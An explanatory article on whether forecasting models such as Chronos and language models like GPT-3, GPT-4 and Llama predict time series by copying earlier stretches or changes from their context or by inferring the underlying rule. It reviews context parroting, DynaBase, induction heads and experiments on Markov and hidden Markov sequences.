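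## Do the models infer rules or copy patterns from the context?

The models do some of each. Chronos often forecasts by copying an earlier stretch of its context, which works well on chaotic systems. Language models can do more than repeat values. One can look up an earlier change and add it to the latest value, and others predict some random sequences almost as well as possible. But searching the context or collecting statistics from it could produce most of these results, so there is little evidence so far that the models work out a formula for the series.

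### The case for rule inference

Infinitely many rules fit any finite series. The numbers 1, 4, 9 and 16 are the first four squares, so the next value could be 25, but a more complicated formula could produce the same four numbers and then 100. Gruver and colleagues describe a bias toward simple, repetitive continuations, which would favour 25. This bias would also help with seasonal data, such as 4.2, 8.6, 1.0, 4.2, 8.6, where the natural next value is 1.0. The ability to add helps with trends, since a model can continue 0.2, 1.6, 3.0, 4.4 by adding 1.4 again.

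The researchers tested this preference on the function x + cos(x), a rising line with a wave on top, plus random noise. A program called PySR searched for formulas that fit the first 70% of the series, combining operations such as addition, multiplication and cosine. It returned formulas of increasing length. The shortest, x + 0.365, captures the line but misses the wave. The longest nest several sines and cosines inside one another. The researchers then measured the probability GPT-3 assigned to each formula's predictions for the rest of the series. The predictions with the highest probability came from formulas that balanced a good fit with a modest length.

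This result fits the theory, but it doesn't separate a preference for simplicity from accuracy. The true rule was simple, so the balanced formulas were probably also the most accurate. Any good forecaster would favour their predictions, including one that copied the wave and shifted it upward. A stricter test would use a simple rule and a complex one that fit the context equally well but predict different continuations.

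GPT-3 also continued many noiseless patterns better than ARIMA and a neural network, but it had trouble with exponential growth and some combinations. On a line plus a cosine, it gave the correct continuation a high probability but generated poor ones. Gruver and colleagues suggest that a correct continuation can be highly probable without being typical of what the model generates. If it has a probability of 5% and thousands of slightly wrong ones share the other 95%, a random draw will usually be wrong. They also suggest that GPT-3 may be able to copy or add in a single step, but not always do both. GPT-4 continued all the deterministic patterns, though it sometimes behaved erratically.

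GPT-4 was worse at naming a function than at continuing it. The researchers gave it code containing eleven functions and a series generated by one of them, and asked which function had produced the series. Told to reason step by step, GPT-4 did much better than chance over 20 trials, but it never recognised three of the functions. Some of its explanations were wrong. In one, it described a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, as starting and ending at zero with one peak and one valley. The naming test can't show whether GPT-4 inferred a rule that it could not put into words or continued the series without using a formula.

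### How to forecast by copying

In Zhang and Gilpin's copying program, context parroting, the number of recent values to match is a setting, *D*. For a context of length *L*, the best match and the forecast are

$$s^*=\arg\min_{D\le s\le L-D}\big\|(x_{s-D+1},\dots,x_s)-(x_{L-D+1},\dots,x_L)\big\| \qquad \hat{x}_{L+i}=x_{s^*+i}$$

Here *s\** is the position where the best match ends. If the copied stretch is shorter than the horizon, the program repeats it.

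Suppose the context is 20, 51, 90, 40, 23, 48, 86, 42, 21, 51 and *D* is 2. The last two values are 21 and 51. The closest earlier pair is 20 and 51, at a distance of 1, while 23 and 48 are at a distance of 3.6. The forecast therefore starts with 90, 40 and 23, the values that followed 20 and 51.

Now suppose the context is 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60. The program skips matches that are too close to the end, so the best remaining match for 50 and 60 is 30 and 40. The trend continues to 70, 80, 90, 100, but the program forecasts 50, 60, 50, 60 because copying cannot produce a value outside the range of the context.

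### What the chaotic systems showed

A chaotic system follows fixed equations, but small errors grow exponentially. The Lyapunov time is how long an error takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, so after seven Lyapunov times an error of 0.001 grows to about 1. Chaotic systems tend to return close to earlier states without repeating them exactly, so they are a natural place to check whether models copy patterns from the context.

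*Zero-shot forecasting of chaotic systems* tested Chronos on 135 chaotic systems, with 20 starting points for each. As far as the researchers know, Chronos's training data contained no series from classical chaotic systems. Given 512 values, Chronos made useful forecasts for up to about one Lyapunov time, and its three largest versions beat every model trained on the same values except N-BEATS. Chronos forecast better when the end of the context resembled an earlier part. This resemblance mattered significantly less for N-BEATS, so the reason can't just be that repetitive series are easier for any model to forecast.

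Chronos may do more than copy, however. The researchers cut the context into short blocks and shuffled them, keeping the final block in place. With long contexts, Chronos still forecast better than from the final block alone. It could have copied within the shuffled blocks, but it may also have learned how often different values occur.

Zhang and Gilpin then compared the copying program with Chronos, Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM-2.0, Time-MoE, Moirai-2.0 and DynaMix, a model trained on dynamical systems. With 512 values of context, the program had the lowest forecast error on the 135 chaotic systems and best reproduced the long-run distribution of their values. It also used about a millionth of the computation that Chronos did. The table shows MAE over 50 steps on four other kinds of data, two simulated and two measured.

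| Data | Copying program | Chronos | TimesFM-2.0 | Time-MoE | Moirai-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turbulent flow | 0.403 | 0.431 | 0.510 | 0.394 | 0.382 |
| Heart recordings | 0.624 | 0.873 | 0.723 | 0.799 | 0.684 |
| Electronic circuits | 0.083 | 0.111 | 0.196 | 0.206 | 0.213 |
| Coupled oscillators | 0.004 | 0.072 | 0.624 | 0.070 | 0.004 |

The differences on turbulence and heart recordings are small compared with the variation between forecasts. Even with no training, the program was competitive on all four.

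These results show that copying is enough to match the models on such data, but not that the models copy. Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Time-MoE often produced forecasts that soon settled near the average, which copying would not do. Zhang and Gilpin attribute this in TimesFM and Time-MoE to training on squared error. If the next value is equally likely to be 1 or −1, a forecast of 0 has the lowest expected squared error, even though 0 never occurs. Chronos instead learns probabilities for separate tokens, so its training does less to encourage averaging. Chronos also beat the copying program when the context was short, perhaps because it could continue a local trend.

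### Why a longer context helps

The error of the copying program falls in a regular way as the context grows. Imagine *L* points scattered along a line of fixed length. The distance from one point to its nearest neighbour is typically proportional to 1/*L*. On a square it is proportional to 1/√*L*, because the points have more room. In general, for states that fill a shape of dimension *d*,

$$\text{error}\propto L^{-1/d}$$

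Halving the error therefore takes four times as much context if the chaotic system's dimension *d* is 2, and 32 times as much if *d* is 5. The dimension need not be a whole number. Across the systems they tested, Zhang and Gilpin found a correlation of about 0.85 between the predicted and measured rates of improvement.

Liu, Boullé and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in LLaMA, whose one-step predictions improved roughly as a power of context length. Zhang and Gilpin's formula could explain this without LLaMA knowing any physics. But many statistical methods improve as a power of the amount of data, so a curve of the same shape doesn't prove that LLaMA uses the same method.

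### From copying values to copying changes

A small modification lets copying continue a trend. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified DynaMix step by step until only a rule called DynaBase remained. In its simplest form, DynaBase finds the context value $c_\tau$ nearest to the current value $z_t$ and calculates

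$$z_{t+1}=c_{\tau+1}+\alpha\,(z_t-c_\tau)$$

With α = 0, DynaBase copies the value that followed the nearest earlier value. With α = 1, it adds the change that followed the nearest earlier value to the current value. In the trend example, the current value is 60 and the nearest earlier value is 50, which was followed by 60. With α = 0, every forecast is therefore 60. With α = 1, the first forecast is 60 + (60 − 50) = 70, and the next is 80.

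The researchers prove that with α = 0 every forecast eventually enters a repeating cycle, so copying can't produce true chaos. An α slightly above 1 makes nearby paths drift apart, as they do in a chaotic system. On 54 chaotic systems, DynaBase with α fixed at 1.006 performed about as well as models trained separately on each system. Zhang and Gilpin accept that copied forecasts are periodic, but point out that a long copied stretch has nearly the same measurable properties as the original. The repetition matters for very long simulations, but hardly at all for a forecast shorter than the copied stretch.

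Fitting α to minimise the one-step error mostly gave values below 1, which are closer to copying. Hemmer and colleagues suggest that training for short-term accuracy encourages copying in general. This is plausible, but they showed it only for a rule with two parameters, not for a large pretrained network.

### Induction heads

Induction heads are copying circuits made of attention heads, which let a model use information from earlier tokens when it processes the current one. For example, after A B C A B, an induction head predicts C.

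*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that this takes two layers of attention. A head in an earlier layer adds information to each token about the token before it, so C includes information about the first B. When the model reaches the second B, the induction head attends to C because it followed the first B, and copies it.

*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) reports that Olsson and colleagues gave six lines of evidence that induction heads are a main source of in-context learning. The evidence for this mechanism is strongest in small models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that removing these heads from a small attention-only model damages in-context learning, and that the heads appear abruptly during training, just as in-context learning improves. The mechanism is more complex in larger models.

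Zhang and Gilpin propose that several induction heads together could perform context parroting, which would explain why text models can forecast numbers. They argue for this by analogy and did not look for the heads in a forecasting model. The analogy is also imperfect because an induction head in its basic form needs the same token to recur, while measured values rarely repeat exactly. A model that gives each number its own token would first have to learn that 50 is close to 51.

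### A circuit that copies differences

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B* (Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined a language model's internals while it continued series that ordinary token copying could not solve. Each series followed a random sequence of steps and later repeated those steps from a different starting value. A shortened example is 403, 405, 400, 407, and later 436, 438, 433. No value occurs twice, but the changes +2 and −5 do, so the next change should be +7 and the next value 440.

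Llama 3.1-8B had an MAE of 4.27 on 10,000 such series. The steps were between 1 and 9 in size, so repeating the last value would miss by about 5 on average. Llama's average error was only about 15% lower than that, so it was far from reliable on this task. Its *R*² was still 0.996 because *R*² compares the errors with the spread of the answers, which could lie anywhere from 0 to 999. Repeating the last value would also have an *R*² close to 1.

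The researchers trained simple linear models to read numbers from Llama's internal activity. These models could recover the relevant earlier difference from the activity at the position where it had occurred, but not from the activity at the final number. This shows that Llama stores the difference, but it doesn't establish whether Llama uses it.

To test whether Llama uses it, they took 100 series that Llama had completed exactly and transplanted parts of its internal activity into a run on a flat series (100, 100, 100, ...). If the next change in the original series was −8, a model that retrieves the change and adds it to the current value should predict 92. The probability of such answers rose sharply when the transplant included the position that held the relevant difference. Llama can therefore retrieve an earlier change and add it to a new number. But the researchers also transplanted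 the signal that directs the final token to the relevant position, so Llama did not have to find the match in the flat series itself.

A model that repeats earlier changes between values is still copying, but it is copying something more abstract than a value. This could explain several of Gruver and colleagues' successes, because the changes are constant in a straight line and repeat with each cycle in x + cos(x). It would not work for exponential growth, since repeating the last change after 1, 2, 4, 8 gives 12 instead of 16. GPT-3 struggled with exponential growth, as we'd expect if it relied on changes, although poor multiplication would have the same effect.

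### Learning the odds of a random sequence

Many processes are random, so a good prediction must give probabilities, but copying one earlier match produces only a single forecast. Liu, Boullé and colleagues tested whether LLaMA could learn these probabilities from the context. They generated Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had four states, written as digits, and its transition probabilities were chosen at random so that LLaMA could not have memorised them.

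After each digit, they read the probabilities that LLaMA gave to the four allowed digits, rescaled them to add up to 1 and compared them with the true ones. Their measure was the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$D_B=-\ln\sum_j\sqrt{p_j\,q_j}$$

Here *p* is the true distribution and *q* the predicted one. If the true probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and the model predicts 0.5 and 0.5, the sum is 0.949 and the distance is 0.053. A perfect prediction has a distance of 0. The distance is a better test than checking the next digit, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty which state will come up.

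The distance fell quickly as LLaMA received more of the chain. The researchers found something similar for a noisy version of the logistic map, a chaotic formula for population growth:

$$x_{t+1}=f(x_t+\varepsilon) \qquad f(x)=3.9\,x\,(1-x)$$

In this formula, the uncertainty about the next value depends on the current one. The curve is flat at *x* = 0.5, so noise has almost no effect there, but it is steep at *x* = 0.1, where the noise roughly triples. The spread of LLaMA's predictions varied in the same way.

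A model could produce these probabilities by counting what followed many earlier matches, though not by copying what followed the single best one. If the state 3 has occurred 60 times, followed 45 times by 1 and 15 times by 2, the obvious estimates are 0.75 for 1 and 0.25 for 2. This is called bigram counting, and Liu, Boullé and colleagues found that LLaMA's error fell along a similar curve to that method's. For the logistic map, a forecaster could similarly collect what followed every value near the current one. Without working out the formula, it would find that the next values cluster tightly when the current value is near 0.5 and spread out when it is near 0.1.

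Their paper's title says that language models learn "governing principles", which is more than the evidence shows. LLaMA learned accurate transition probabilities for the states it had seen. To test whether it had learned the formula, researchers could leave out part of the range, such as all values between 0.2 and 0.3, and have the model predict what follows 0.25. The formula still gives an answer there, but a model that only tallied past transitions would have no nearby examples to count.

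### When the state is hidden

Counting pairs is no longer the best method if the observations don't reveal the state. In a hidden Markov model, an unseen state changes at random and affects what we observe. For example, a fault might make high readings from a machine more likely, but no single reading proves there is a fault. The best prediction combines evidence from many past readings.

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen and Llama models on 234 hidden Markov processes with up to 2,048 observations. When the process was not too random and its hidden state changed quickly, the models' accuracy approached that of a method that knew the true probabilities, and their predicted distributions converged toward the true ones. The models learned more slowly, or failed, when the hidden state persisted for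 long or the process was very random. Qwen2.5-7B predicted better than a method that counted sequences of up to four symbols, so such counts don't explain its accuracy.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much the same team, tried to identify the method the models use by comparing the predictions of 12 language models with those of several known algorithms in 75 settings. No algorithm matched the models in every setting, but three types came close. Two fit a function of the last few observations, and the third, a spectral method, predicts from the frequencies of short runs of symbols. The researchers confidently ruled out Baum–Welch, which estimates the parameters of the hidden process and, of the methods tested, comes closest to explicitly inferring the rule.

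Altering simple patterns of internal activity affected the models' predictions, and these patterns differed between types of process. So the models apparently have several ways to summarise a context and use whichever suits it. These methods learn a relationship and apply it to new combinations of symbols, which goes beyond copying from the context. But the sequences consisted of arbitrary symbols, so the experiments did not test arithmetic or the prediction of values outside the observed range.

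### Tests that could separate the accounts

A decisive test needs a series whose next value can be computed from a rule but not copied from earlier in the series. One example is 5, 22, 73, 24, 79, 42, 32. Each value is the remainder when three times the previous value, plus 7, is divided by 101, so the next value is 2. Neither the values nor the changes between them repeat, so there is nothing useful to copy. The table gives the predictions for this and other tests.

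| Test | Copying values | Copying changes | Inferring the rule | Closest existing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend beyond the observed range | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | GPT-4 and Chronos succeeded |
| Exponential growth | Fails | Falls behind | Succeeds | GPT-3 and Chronos struggled, GPT-4 did better |
| Earlier changes at new values | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Llama 3.1-8B succeeded on some series |
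| Arithmetic rule with no repeats | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Apparently none for direct forecasting |
| New regime with a known cause | Fails unless the context contains a similar regime | Usually fails on the same condition | Succeeds if the rule covers the cause | Partly tested on TimesFM-3 |

Current language models could probably solve the arithmetic example by reasoning in writing or running code. That would show that they can infer rules, but not that they do so when they continue a list of digits directly. The test should therefore compare the same model with and without written reasoning. It should also use new rules, because a model could recognise a straight line or an exponential curve from its training.

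Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026) ran the closest test of a changing regime in *Zero-Shot Long-Term Forecasting in Foundation Models for Non-Autonomous Dynamical Systems*. They simulated the Rössler system, which switches between regular cycles and chaos as a control setting changes, and gave the forecasting models the future values of that setting. DynaBase produced cycles and chaos at the right times, but TimesFM-3 did not, so it failed to infer how the setting affected the system.

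DynaBase's success is not evidence of rule inference, because it treats the control setting as another variable to match. It finds moments in the context when both the system and the setting were similar to the current ones. Hemmer and colleagues expect it to do worse when the setting moves outside the range in the context. A stricter test would include only the regular cycles in the context and then move the setting far enough to cause chaos.

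In the same study, newer foundation models seem to do more than copy on everyday data. On electricity use, TimesFM-3 had a MASE of 1.1 and Chronos-2 1.5, compared with 2.8 for DynaBase. On ETTh1, DynaBase was slightly ahead, with 1.0 against 1.1 for Chronos-2 and 1.2 for TimesFM-3. For recordings of people running and jumping, DynaBase kept the body moving realistically while Chronos-2 drifted into a single frozen pose, but TimesFM-3 had the lowest MASE. Each result comes from only three stretches of data, so small differences mean little.

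A model can fail to follow a rule without copying from the context. For example, TimesFM-3 forecast a fall after a growth curve had levelled off, as described earlier. Copying the flat stretch would have given a more accurate forecast.

### Is copying a shortcut?

Copying is a long-established forecasting method. The seasonal naive method copies the values from exactly one season earlier. Context parroting also closely resembles simplex projection, a technique from 1990 that averages what followed several similar stretches. The theoretical basis for copying is Takens' theorem, by which a long enough run of recent values from one variable identifies the state of a whole deterministic system, under fairly general conditions. A close match between two runs then means that the system was in nearly the same state both times, so it should do nearly the same thing next. This holds for systems as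 different as hearts and electronic circuits, so copying is a very general forecasting method.

Copying assumes that the system's behaviour stays the same, and it needs a context long enough to contain a good match. A complicated system may never return close enough to an earlier state within the available data. Copying also can't predict the effect of a change that has not happened before, such as a doubled price, whereas someone who knew the rule could.

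Zhang and Gilpin write that a foundation model that can't beat parroting has arguably failed to learn the underlying physics. That seems right, but beating parroting doesn't prove that a model has learned the physics, since it could do so by adding changes or averaging several matches. They also suggest extending parroting to handle trends and using it as a standard baseline in place of the naive forecasts. This would be an easy improvement to current benchmarks, because it would show how much of a model's lead over seasonal naive comes from finding a better stretch to copy.
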